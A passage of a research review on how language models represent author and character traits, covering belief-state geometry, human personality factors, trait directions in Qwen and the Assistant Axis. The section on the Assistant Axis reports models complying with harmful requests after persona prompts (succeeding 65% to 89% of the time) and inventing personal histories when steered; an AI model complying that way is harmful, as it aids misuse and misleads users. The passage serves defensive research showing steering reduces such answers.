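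Tests on large pretrained models fit the general idea better than the specific mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sentences about which languages people speak. The correct answer in the third sentence was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering the model along the difference of means, from "false" towards "true", tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. But all the sentences were about the same relation, so the model may have learned only that the languages in this list were unreliable.

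Ravfogel and colleagues also examined saved training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on web text. By step 10,000, the model could complete 55% of the test facts, and a probe for whether the preceding statements were true scored 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. At the end of training, the figures were 87.5% and 0.83. Memorisation and truth detection therefore overlapped much more than in the small networks, perhaps because new facts keep appearing in web text throughout training. The researchers found no evidence that normalisation created the truth direction in this model. The direction emerged gradually over many layers, and they present their mechanism as one possibility among several.

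### Beliefs about a hidden state that changes

Unlike a writer's honesty, which may last for a whole document, a character's mood can change from one line to the next. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied text from hidden Markov models, which are random processes with a changing hidden state.

Imagine an author with three moods, called A, B and C. Before writing each letter, the author stays in the same mood with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. The author then writes the letter that matches the mood with probability 0.6, and each of the other two letters with probability 0.2. A reader sees only the letters. The ideal reader keeps a probability for each mood and updates it as follows:

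new belief in mood j ∝ P(letter | mood j) × sum over moods i of [old belief in i × P(change from i to j)]

| Text so far | Mood A | Mood B | Mood C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| AA | 73% | 13% | 13% |
| AB | 32% | 51% | 17% |

Shai and colleagues call such a set of probabilities a belief state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so two numbers specify them, and each belief state is a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues used a process with this structure, and the points for all its possible texts form a fractal. This makes the test demanding, because a rough estimate of the mood would blur the pattern.

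They trained a small transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next letter, then fitted a linear map from the stream to the ideal belief states. A plane in the stream closely reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which text, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the map had not imposed the shape on the data. The pattern became sharper as training went on and the loss fell.

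Some belief states give identical predictions for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Shai and colleagues tested whether a network would distinguish such states by training it on a process that repeatedly writes two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. Someone who starts reading in the middle has to work out where in the cycle the process is. There are 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit. The trained network still distinguished them. Distances between the ideal belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. Training on next-token prediction can therefore lead a network to keep information that is useful only for predicting later tokens.

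But the whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers. An auditor who probed one layer at a time could miss a character variable spread across layers.

Good prediction doesn't require the linear arrangement either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The linear form in trained networks is therefore an experimental finding about what training produces.

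Much larger models can build estimates of the same kind while reading a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes at the best layer accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the ideal belief states. When they replaced the relevant part of a language model's activity with the representation of an unrelated belief state, the model's predictions became much worse.

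The models thus inferred both the kind of source and its current state, much as a reader must infer an author's character and mood. But they needed thousands of letters to do so, and Balcells and colleagues had chosen processes that the models could predict well.

### Ten dimensions or 242

A belief state over three moods needs only two numbers, but the count grows quickly when authors differ in several ways. Suppose an author may be careful or careless, and polite or rude. A full set of probabilities for the four combinations needs three numbers. A reader might instead keep one number for carelessness and another for rudeness. With five traits of three levels each, there are 3⁵ = 243 kinds of author. The full set of probabilities, called the joint representation, then needs 242 numbers. A factored representation, which keeps the traits separate, needs only two numbers per trait, or ten in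 total.

| Three-level traits | Joint representation | Factored representation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |
| 40 | about 12 billion billion | 80 |

The factored form loses no information if the evidence in the text never links the reader's beliefs about different traits. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks learn this form. They ran five independent random processes, each of which takes two numbers to track. At every step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens. The network received only that token, with no indication that it combined five separate outputs.

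After training, 11 dimensions covered 95% of the variance in the network's final-layer activity. At the same cutoff, theory predicts 10 dimensions for the factored representation and 135 for the joint one (fewer than 242, because some dimensions hardly vary). Linear maps recovered the state of all five processes. Each process's plane was nearly at right angles to the others. The five sets of activity needed 14 dimensions in total when measured separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared very little.

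The main network's residual stream had only 120 numbers, too few for the full joint representation. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with up to 480 numbers, and those networks also learned factored representations. The result was the same when the processes formed a chain, with each influencing the next, because updating on each token still left the reader's beliefs about the processes separate.

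The output formula may partly explain why networks factor. When five independent processes determine a token, its probability is the product of five probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms. A transformer computes its logits as a linear function of its final state, so it can easily use a sum of five small contributions. It is less clear how strongly networks would factor in middle layers, or when traits interact in their effects on the text.

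### Networks that factor when they shouldn't

Shai and colleagues tested whether networks favour the factored form even when it is incorrect. They replaced a fraction ε (epsilon) of the tokens with random ones, so each token is informative about either all of the separate processes or none of them. This links the reader's beliefs about the processes, which makes the factored form incorrect.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose all four combinations of careful or careless and polite or rude are equally common, and each has its own token. Half of the time, noise replaces the author's token with one of the four at random. A reader who sees the "careless and rude" token should give that combination a 62.5% chance and each of the other three 12.5%. The author is therefore 75% likely to be careless and 75% likely to be rude. If the reader then learns that the author is careless, the chance of rudeness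 should rise to 83%, because the token is now more likely to be genuine. A reader who kept only the two separate estimates would leave it at 75%.

With noise on 0.1% to 50% of the tokens, the networks first compressed their activity to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to the factored form. With more noise, they slowly added dimensions later, as training continued to reduce the loss. Even when half of the tokens were random, the final activity looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring, even when it makes their predictions somewhat less accurate.

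The order of events supports this, but a more ordinary explanation also fits. The separate estimates account for most of the possible improvement in the loss and the links between them for less, so the network may simply learn the separate estimates first. In either case, a network can go through a stage in which its estimates of traits are simpler than the data warrant, and it leaves that stage only if training continues to reduce the loss. It is unclear whether larger models, trained for longer, would add dimensions to their value dispositions in the same way.

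The preference was also weaker in older types of network. A small recurrent network used about ten dimensions, as the transformers did, but one with a state twice as large used about 16. LSTMs spread their activity over even more dimensions, although they stayed closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

Factoring prevents the rapid growth shown in the middle column of the table, but the number of dimensions still increases with every trait added. Many traits could share a few dimensions only if they were strongly correlated among authors. Shai and colleagues made their five processes independent in the main experiment, so these results are not evidence that a few dimensions can hold any number of traits.

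### Authors built in by the experimenter

In all the small-model experiments, the experimenter decided in advance how many numbers a perfect estimate of the author would need. Andreas's three types need at most two, Ravfogel and colleagues' hidden bit needs one, and the five processes need ten. In the experiments that measured how many the networks used, the results were close to these values. This is good evidence that training can find a compact variable when the data contain one, but it doesn't show how many numbers are needed to describe the people who wrote the web.

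The artificial authors are also few and sharply distinct. An encyclopedia contributor is A-type, B-type or O-type, and an example about capitals is either reliable or random, whereas real writers are careless to different degrees and about different things. In their 2024 experiments, Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. They point out that for natural language the full set of belief states would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress them. Their experiments do not show what it would discard.

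These artificial texts also differ from real text in that the hidden author is nearly the only thing worth learning about. In real text, an author's honesty competes with grammar, topic and everything else for the network's capacity. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried to recreate that competition. Jerpelea treated eight unrelated directions as if they were arranged in a ring. While a language model wrote ordinary-looking English, Jerpelea steered it along one direction at a time, switching to a neighbouring one about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on about 100 million tokens of this text.

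An ideal reader with full knowledge of the process could name the active direction 76% of the time. A linear probe on the new network was right 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing, and accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal reader's probabilities. Jerpelea also trained a comparison network on text in which the steering jumped at random among the eight directions instead of following the ring. On the original text, this network's probe was right 52% of the time and accounted for 41% of the variation. Most of what the first probe could read therefore came from recognising the eight kinds of text, and learning how the hidden variable changes over time added only a little. A weak hidden variable in realistic text was much harder for the network to track than the hidden states in the toy languages, but a small network trained on limited text may not be a good guide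 to how well a large one would do.

The experimenters also knew the correct author type or the ideal belief state for every token, so they could train a probe on it. Web text has no such labels for malice, and researchers who build a probe for it must first decide which passages count as malicious.

None of the artificial authors is malicious or deferential. Only Joshi and colleagues tested whether a trait carries over to a kind of behaviour that was absent from that agent's training data. Their result suggests that a large language model would form a general honesty variable only if human writers resemble the clustered agents, which would have to be checked by studying people.

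## The low-dimensional structure of human judgements of character

Whether real writers and characters resemble Joshi and colleagues' clustered agents depends on which traits go together. Psychologists have studied this for about a century, mostly by asking people to judge one another, and have found that judgements of hundreds of traits vary mainly along a few axes. A language model's training text is full of such judgements, so its trait variables might be compact because the judgements already have this structure, regardless of the network's inductive biases.

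### From dictionary words to five or six factors

According to the lexical hypothesis, differences between people that matter to a community end up in its language, and the most important ones tend to get single words. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert used a dictionary to list nearly 18,000 English words for describing people. Later researchers cut the list to a few hundred adjectives and asked volunteers how well each one described them or someone they knew. They then looked for a small number of factors, or weighted combinations of adjectives, that would account for the correlations between the ratings.

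The best-known result is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress) and openness to experience. HEXACO, a rival model from 2004 that draws on studies in several European and Asian languages, adds a sixth factor, honesty-humility. If HEXACO is right, people judge honesty partly independently of agreeableness, and a single direction for "good character" would not distinguish honest people from merely pleasant ones.

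Neither list is settled. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) notes that several recent attempts to find the same factors failed, particularly outside Western cultures. It also reanalyses an influential Big Five data set from 1996, which contains 899 ratings of people on 435 adjectives. The first two or three factors stayed much the same regardless of how many were extracted, but the fourth and fifth were much less clear. Together, the five explained only 22.4% of the variance.

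A dominant factor can easily leave most of the variance unexplained. Suppose that each of forty traits correlates at 0.3 with each of the others. The first principal component then covers:

(1 + 39 × 0.3) / 40 = 32% of the variance

The other 39 components each cover 1.75% of the variance, about two-thirds in total. The first is eighteen times as large as any of them. A person's position on the first component would help predict any of the forty traits, but it would be a poor substitute for measuring the trait of interest directly.

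### Warmth and competence

Other psychologists studied which traits people expect to find together. In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues collected judgements of how similar traits were and mapped them using multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together. The map arranged the traits along two axes, one social and one intellectual. *Managing an Agent's Self-Presentational Strategies During an Interaction* describes the social axis as running from traits such as sociable, honest and warm to unsociable and cold, and the intellectual axis as running from intelligent and skillful to foolish and irresponsible.

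Susan Fiske and colleagues later called the two dimensions warmth and competence. As *Relations of social cognition with affective states* describes, they explain these dimensions by people's need to know what a stranger intends and whether he is able to do it. People can judge someone high on one dimension and low on the other. For example, they tend to see lawyers as competent but cold and housewives as warm but less competent, according to *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*. In one study, warmth and competence accounted for almost 82% of the variance in global impressions of well-known people. But a global impression is much easier to predict than a person's position on hundreds of separate traits.

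This scheme puts the word "honest" on the warmth axis, so it doesn't separate honesty from friendliness. Koch, Smith and colleagues ran five studies with 7,972 participants and validated a finer division that splits warmth into friendliness and morality, and the second dimension into ability and assertiveness. A model that tracked only warmth would make its worst mistakes about people like successful swindlers, who are friendly but not moral.

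Ratings of fictional characters show a similar pattern with more than two axes. Visitors to an online quiz rate characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave", and Dodds, Zimmerman and colleagues analysed the results for 2,000 characters and 464 traits. *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (Zhang, Prama and colleagues, 2026) reports that six dimensions covered 74.6% of the variance. The first three, which capture the most variance, run from fool to hero, from angel to demon, and from traditionalist to adventurer. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) calls these three primary and the other three secondary.

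The contrast with the 22.4% in the 1996 data arises partly because each character's score is a mean over many raters, which cancels out individual quirks. Fictional characters may also be more exaggerated than the volunteers' friends. The number of dimensions also depends on who is being rated. Zhang and colleagues found that the angel–demon dimension collapses within the cast of *Friends*, because all six main characters are sympathetic.

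### Comparing 385 traits in people and a model

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used the same quiz to test whether a language model's trait directions are related to one another in the same way as human trait judgements. They used 77 million ratings from 3.4 million anonymous sessions to calculate how strongly each pair of traits correlated across 2,000 characters. The resulting table was very stable, with tables from two random halves of the raters correlating at 0.998.

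They then built a matching table from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, in four steps.

1. For each trait, another model wrote ten everyday scenarios in which people at opposite ends of the scale would act differently.
2. Qwen answered each scenario in the role of a character known for one end of the scale, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". With five characters and three attempts each, this gave 150 answers per end.
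3. A third model scored the answers, and the researchers kept those that clearly expressed one end of the scale.
4. They computed the difference-of-means direction between the two ends from Qwen's activity at layer 20, which has 3,584 numbers.

The procedure worked for 385 traits, which form 73,920 pairs. Across these pairs, the similarity between Qwen's directions for two traits correlated at 0.77 with the human correlation between those traits, so each measure accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other. Randomly relabelling the traits gave correlations near zero.

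Synonyms could produce some of this agreement, since any model that captures word meaning will give similar directions to near-synonyms such as "kind" and "caring". Geng and colleagues therefore linked all traits whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or above, or at -0.8 or below, and dropped every pair within a linked group. This removed about a fifth of the pairs and lowered the correlation only to 0.71.

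Most individual traits matched well, with a median of 0.80. The best match was "empath" to "psychopath", at 0.92. The worst included "Coke" to "Pepsi" and "activist" to "nonpartisan", where raters mostly stayed near the middle of the scale or had little information to judge by.

A less obvious problem is that the human ratings helped to build the model's directions. For each trait, Geng and colleagues chose the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated characters for role-play. The 877 characters filled up to 3,850 places, so each helped to define about four traits on average. If the same villain is used for both "cruel" and "arrogant", the two directions will share that villain's peculiarities and look similar because human raters put him at the top of both lists.

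Geng and colleagues checked how much the names mattered on 220 traits. The correlation was 0.78 when the prompt gave both the character and the trait, 0.71 when it gave only the character, and 0.64 when it gave only the trait. The last figure is the fairest estimate of how well the model captures the traits without help from the ratings, and it is still high. But for 18 of the 54 scales with one morally worse end, prompts without characters did not yield enough answers at that end, which the researchers attribute to the model's training to behave well. The comparison without characters is therefore weakest for malice and related traits.

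### Two large components and a long tail

In a principal component analysis of the 385 directions, the first component explained 37% of the variance, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%. Traits such as "knowledgeable" to "ignorant", "vague" to "precise" and "deep" to "shallow" dominated the first component, and "warm" to "cold", "forgiving" to "vengeful" and "cruel" to "kind" dominated the second. Geng and colleagues identify these two components with the intellectual and social axes of Rosenberg's map.

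The order is a little surprising, because the main factor in studies of trait words is usually closer to warmth. Several traits on Qwen's first component, including "small vocabulary" to "big vocabulary" and "factual" to "exaggerating", describe how someone talks as much as how well they think. The activity came from passages Qwen had written in character, so differences in writing style may have enlarged this component.

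The remaining 41% of the variance is spread thinly. It takes 21 components to reach 90%. Another summary, the participation ratio, combines the variances of all the components:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / sum of the squared variances

The ratio would be k if k components had equal variance and the rest had none. For these directions it is 5.16. With the first component removed, the correlation with the human table was still 0.61, so the agreement does not depend on a single axis of good and bad.

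Qwen's traits are therefore roughly compact, in the sense that they share a few dimensions. However, the two main axes miss much of what distinguishes one trait from another, and they may miss most of the difference between honesty and friendliness. The variance shares also depend on the quiz, whose volunteers supplied the traits. An inventory with more words for intellect would produce a larger intellectual component.

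Geng and colleagues did not steer the model along any of the directions, and they point out that a matching geometry does not establish that the model uses it. Their result therefore does not show whether steering along any of these directions would change a broad range of the model's behaviour.

### Reading character from quoted lines

The directions came from answers that Qwen wrote in character, so they might have captured only features of those answers. To test this, Geng and colleagues took 256 characters they had not used in the prompts and collected at least 300 words of each one's dialogue from Wikiquote. The dialogue contained almost no trait words. The researchers ran each character's lines through Qwen, averaged its activity, and measured how closely the average matched each of the 385 directions. They then compared the resulting personality profiles with the human ratings.

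Over all 385 traits, the median correlation was 0.33, and about 95% of characters had a positive correlation. Over the 195 traits on which the model's and the raters' tables had matched most closely, the median was 0.40, and the correlation for Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* was 0.77.

That is moderate evidence that the directions apply to text written by other people. However, the significance test shuffled the traits and not the characters, so part of the agreement could come from a profile that most characters share. For example, most characters may be rated more brave than cowardly, and most dialogue may score that way too. Comparing each character's lines with other characters' ratings would show how much of the agreement comes from this shared profile.

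For 7% of characters, the correlation on the 195 traits was negative, which Geng and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between how the characters talk and what they are like. Little John from *Robin Hood* speaks bluntly, and his lines scored as cold and self-interested, but human raters consider him a warm companion. Aladdin's clever talk scored as studious. Denny Crane, a declining and absent-minded lawyer in *Boston Legal*, scored as focused and precise because he speaks with confidence.

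Human raters had watched these characters act, while the model's activity reflected only their lines. A model that read the whole story might do better, since the narration and plot of novels and screenplays often show what characters do. But a deceiver's words misrepresent his nature, so an auditor who applied such directions to a character's speech could mistake charm for goodwill.

### Other models

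Geng and colleagues studied only one model, which had already been post-trained, so their result alone cannot establish that pretraining produced the structure. Cutler and Condon provide further evidence from an earlier study of DeBERTa, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They put each of the 435 adjectives from the 1996 study into a sentence about someone's personality, next to two blanks, and recorded the model's activity at the blanks. Adjectives that lead the model to predict similar words produce similar activity there.

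The first three factors resembled those in the human ratings, with similarity scores of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Cutler and Condon follow a convention in which fair similarity starts at 0.85, so the second and third matches are loose. Neuroticism and openness did not emerge as separate factors. Large versions of the model with only pretraining did about as well.

Among the 18 models compared, trait structure depended on the kind of text and training. A model adapted to health records matched the others well only on the first factor, and one adapted to detect toxic comments had essentially a single dimension. Adapting a network to a narrow task can thus leave it with fewer trait dimensions than ordinary language supports.

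In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) gave models personal stories and measured the probability of each of 100 adjectives as a description of the story's author. Five factors explained 74.3% of the variance, and each corresponded to one of the Big Five. But GPT-4 had written the stories from instructions that specified the author's Big Five traits. The researchers found about as many dimensions as the data's creators had put in, as in the small-model experiments with artificial authors.

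Models' answers to questionnaires match the human trait structure less consistently. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) compared correlations between traits in such answers with those in human answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.432, against a benchmark of 0.558 from comparing people with other people, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not reproduce the human pattern. Prama and colleagues had 22 models rate themselves on the quiz's 464 traits and found weaker, sometimes contradictory structure in the open models, which included a Qwen 2.5 model of the size Geng and colleagues used. Either models' self-reports are a poor guide to their internal directions, or the internal match is less general than one experiment suggests.

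### Whose structure is it?

Two traits can be correlated in people's judgements even if they are not correlated in the people being judged. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) separates the possible reasons for correlated judgements. Two reasons concern the people being judged, since a common cause may produce both traits or one trait may produce the other. The others concern the words or the judges. The two words may overlap in meaning, a judge who likes someone may rate that person well on everything (the halo effect), and some judges agree with almost any description.

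The most sceptical answer is the systematic distortion hypothesis of the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade. They reviewed seven studies in which observers recorded people's behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. The pattern of correlations among the ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with the similarity of the words' meanings. The pattern in the recorded behaviour correlated only 0.26 with the similarity of meanings and about 0.25 with the pattern in the ratings. Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that observers use the meanings of words to fill in behaviour they did not see, so someone who remembers that Ann praised a colleague will also remember her as encouraging, even without having seen her encourage anyone.

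Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, blamed the apparent distortion on the way observers had recorded behaviour. Observers usually gave each act one label and scored it zero on all the others. Romer and Revelle illustrated the problem with eight traits arranged in a circle, where neighbours such as "dominant" and "arrogant" should correlate at 0.71. The correlation is −0.14 if eight acts each receive only their best label, but 0.67 if observers score every act on all eight traits, from 2 for the best fit to −2 for the opposite. In their own experiment, the link between meaning and memory disappeared when they took account of full scores given at the time, but the apparent distortion returned when they used single labels.

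This defends the observers' memory, but Romer and Revelle themselves hold that the meanings of words shape how people describe an act in the first place. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, add that the kind of word matters. They hypothesize that verbs for what someone did distinguish people in particular situations and, unlike trait adjectives, are not affected by similarity of meaning. If so, a model might learn a tighter structure from passages that call people cruel or kind than from passages that only report their actions.

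If the structure belongs to the people described, a shared variable should help a model predict anyone's behaviour, including that of the real authors of its training text. How much it helps depends on the strength of the correlation. For two traits with normal (bell-shaped) distributions and correlation r, knowing one provides this much information about the other:

−½ log₂(1 − r²) bits

That is 0.07 bits when r is 0.3 and 0.49 bits when r is 0.7. A network would gain little from merging weakly related traits.

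If the structure comes from the people describing character rather than the people described, much of the training text still contains it. Writers supply all of a fictional character's conduct, so if novelists believe that cruel people also lie, cruel characters in novels will lie more often. Training would therefore favor a compact character variable. It would favor a compact author variable less strongly, because a forum user's rudeness may be only weakly related to his honesty. A network that used the same direction for both would apply a folk theory of character to its predictions about real writers, and training would correct the resulting errors only where they raised the loss enough. The Assistant is also a character, so folk theory might be enough to make its traits vary together.

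The third possibility is that the extraction method created the structure. A model that has to act out extreme cruelty may exaggerate by adding coldness and arrogance, and the filter for clear-cut answers would tend to keep these exaggerated answers. The resulting directions would then be less separate than the ones the model uses when it reads about ordinary people. This probably explains some of the match in Geng and colleagues' experiment, but hardly all of it, since DeBERTa gave a related structure without any role-play.

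Much of this structure probably comes from the people making the judgements rather than the people they describe. Cutler and Condon conclude that most of what raters have in common reflects the meanings of the words, although they distinguish this from the claim that traits exist only in the observer's mind. The comparisons with models described here all use human judgements as the standard, so they cannot separate the two sources. Separating them would require records of what the same writers did on different occasions, such as whether those who were abusive in one discussion made more false claims in another.

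## Measurements of character directions in large models

Human ratings show which traits people group together, but not how a network stores them. To find out, researchers record the activity of models trained on real text and look for directions along which a trait or role varies. In some cases a few directions, or even just one, capture much of the variation. The number needed depends on which roles the researchers choose, how they average the activity, and where in a text they measure it.

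### The sentiment neuron

Andreas discusses an early case, a network trained on Amazon reviews in which a single unit tracked whether a review was favourable. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) compared that unit with the whole network in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*.

On film reviews, a simple threshold on this unit separated positive from negative with 92.30% accuracy, while a linear classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Sentiment is therefore compact in the readable sense, because one number contained nearly everything a linear classifier could learn about it from this network. Fixing the unit's value also shifted the tone of the reviews the network generated, though those generated at the negative setting sometimes still contained a positive sentence.

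A single unit rarely represents an author or character variable by itself. One reason this can happen in an LSTM may be that much of the calculation acts on each unit separately, unlike in a transformer's residual stream.

The variable was also closely tied to the network's training corpus. On reviews of local businesses, the network's accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew 10,000-fold, and its final accuracy was slightly below that of a classifier that counts short word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network, which was trained on product reviews, had not learned about qualities such as hospitality. They studied only one trait, so their experiment does not test whether many traits share a few dimensions.

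### A space of 275 roles

The most detailed evidence on that question comes from the role space of Lu and colleagues, who studied chat models from three developers: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, each model answered 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, under five instructions, giving 1,200 answers. GPT-4.1-mini classified each answer as playing the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers averaged the chat model's activity at a middle layer over the successful answers.

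They later repeated the procedure with 240 traits, such as *acerbic* and *methodical*, using a difference-of-means direction for each trait.

| Model | Role averages | Components for 70% of role variance | Components for 70% of trait variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

These figures support the claim that the variables are compact in the sense of sharing a few dimensions. The trait figures support it more directly because each point in that analysis is a trait direction. But the other 30% of the variance is spread across hundreds of smaller components, and a trait that matters for safety could lie mostly in those.

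Only the first role component is clearly common to all three models. It runs from fantastical characters such as *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* to *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant*, and the roles' positions on it correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. The second component is similar in Qwen and Llama (a correlation of 0.89), where it separates collective beings such as *swarm* and *hive* from individuals such as *teenager*, but Gemma's runs from *chef* and *bartender* to *theorist*. On the third component, the correlation between Qwen and Llama is only 0.56, and Gemma's component is nearly unrelated to either. The first three trait components were more consistent across models, with no correlation below 0.70.

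The models' ordinary answers, given without a role, lie 3% of the way in from the edge of the range that the roles cover on the first component, and at least 27% of the way in on each of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first component as similarity to the Assistant. They define the Assistant Axis as the average activity during ordinary answers minus the average over fully played roles. This direction lines up reasonably well with the first component. The cosine between them, which would be 1 if they had the same direction, is above 0.71 at the middle layer.

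Being close to the Assistant is different from being good. In one test, a model played a role for one turn and then received a harmful request. The further its activity had been from the Assistant end, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the model complied more often as a *demon* than as an *angel*, although the two roles lie about equally far from the Assistant, so something other than position on this axis must distinguish them.

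### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also tested whether steering the models along the axis changes their behavior. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as *lawyer*, which the models normally adopt while still describing themselves as AI. When they steered away from the Assistant, the models more often took on the role completely. Qwen invented birthplaces and years of professional experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began writing mystical, theatrical prose.

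Steering towards the Assistant made the models harder to misuse. Lu and colleagues tested prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. These prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering, and significantly less often with it. The steered models usually engaged with the request but redirected it towards something harmless.

Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers also tried a milder intervention in Qwen and Llama. They set a minimum position on the axis and adjusted the model's activity only when it dropped below that minimum, moving it back up to the minimum. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They had to apply the limit at several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

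These results support the broad-lever sense, since one direction at each layer affects how a model describes itself, how it writes and whether it helps with harmful requests. However, steering along this direction moves the model towards or away from a whole character and doesn't control honesty or malice separately.

### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues used two methods to look for the Assistant Axis in base models, because an axis created by post-training would be poor evidence about what pretraining on human text produces.

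First, they ran the role-played answers from the chat version of Gemma through the base version and repeated the analysis. The first three components closely matched those of the chat version, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The base version therefore distinguishes these roles in much the same way when it processes the chat version's answers, but it might distinguish characters differently in text it generates itself.

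Second, they used the axis from chat models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. With steering towards the Assistant, the completions described more therapists and consultants, fewer people with a religious purpose, and more traits such as *friendly* and *helpful*. Other effects differed between the models, with Gemma's speakers becoming less outgoing and less anxious and Llama's becoming less creative and curious.

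Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis is inherited mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and acquires further associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. The experiments support the claim that some of the axis is inherited better than the claim that most of it is. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features are easier to find, and that applies here. If post-training added something to the axis that the base model has no use for, steering the base model with that addition would produce no recognisable change in its completions. The test can therefore detect what the base and post-trained models share, but it can't measure how much post-training added.

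### Other lists, other axes

*Where is the Mind?* describes the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space as promising but limited, because it came from a single study of 275 roles. Other lists of roles produce different leading axes.

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, used 75 roles in five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to national and global figures such as the president of the World Bank. They asked the same 240 questions as Lu and colleagues. In Qwen3-8B, the first component explained 52.6% of the variance and pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between large-scale and small-scale roles (a cosine of 0.972). This direction was fairly distinct from the Assistant Axis, and removing the Assistant Axis did not change the order of the five levels.

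*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) included cultural identities and writing styles among its personas. The first component ran from refusal to frustration, the second from Chinese to Indian culture, and the third from emoji to capital letters. In Geng and colleagues' set of 385 traits, the leading axes were intellect and warmth.

Each of these directions may be real, but their order depends on the list of roles as well as the network. Suppose a network represents honest roles at +1 along some direction and dishonest ones at −1. If a fraction p of the roles on the list are dishonest, the variance along that direction is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when half the roles are dishonest and 0.36 when a tenth are. Changing the list could therefore move honesty from the first component to the fourth without any change in the network. Resemblance to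 a consultant comes first in Lu and colleagues' results, which is unsurprising because their list includes ghosts, swarms and leviathans.

An axis could also come from word choice, since a worried parent and a central banker use different words. To test this, Qin and colleagues gave models different role instructions and then had them process identical text. The roles still fell in nearly the right order along the axis, with rank correlations of 0.93 in Qwen3-8B and 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the models carry information about the role that is not in the words they are processing.

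A related experiment varied scale, emotion and formality separately. In Qwen, after controlling for emotion and formality, scale accounted for 94% of the relevant variation at the end of the role instruction and 4% during the fixed text. In Llama, the figures were 74% and 15%. The order persisted during the fixed text, but the signal was much weaker relative to the rest of the activity.

In Qwen, the direction also changed between the role instruction and the model's answers. The axes measured at these two places had a cosine of 0.16, so they were nearly perpendicular. A variable can thus be easy to read at each point in a text even if its direction changes from one point to another.

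### Effective ranks

Several studies summarise a set of directions by its effective rank, another name for the participation ratio defined earlier. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, measured it for eight personas that correspond to stages of solving a problem, such as a planner, an explorer and a verifier. They computed each persona's difference-of-means direction from answers given under instructions to adopt or to avoid its behaviour. All four of their models except Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had training in step-by-step reasoning.

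| Directions or averages | Model | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 8 reasoning personas | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 3.74 |
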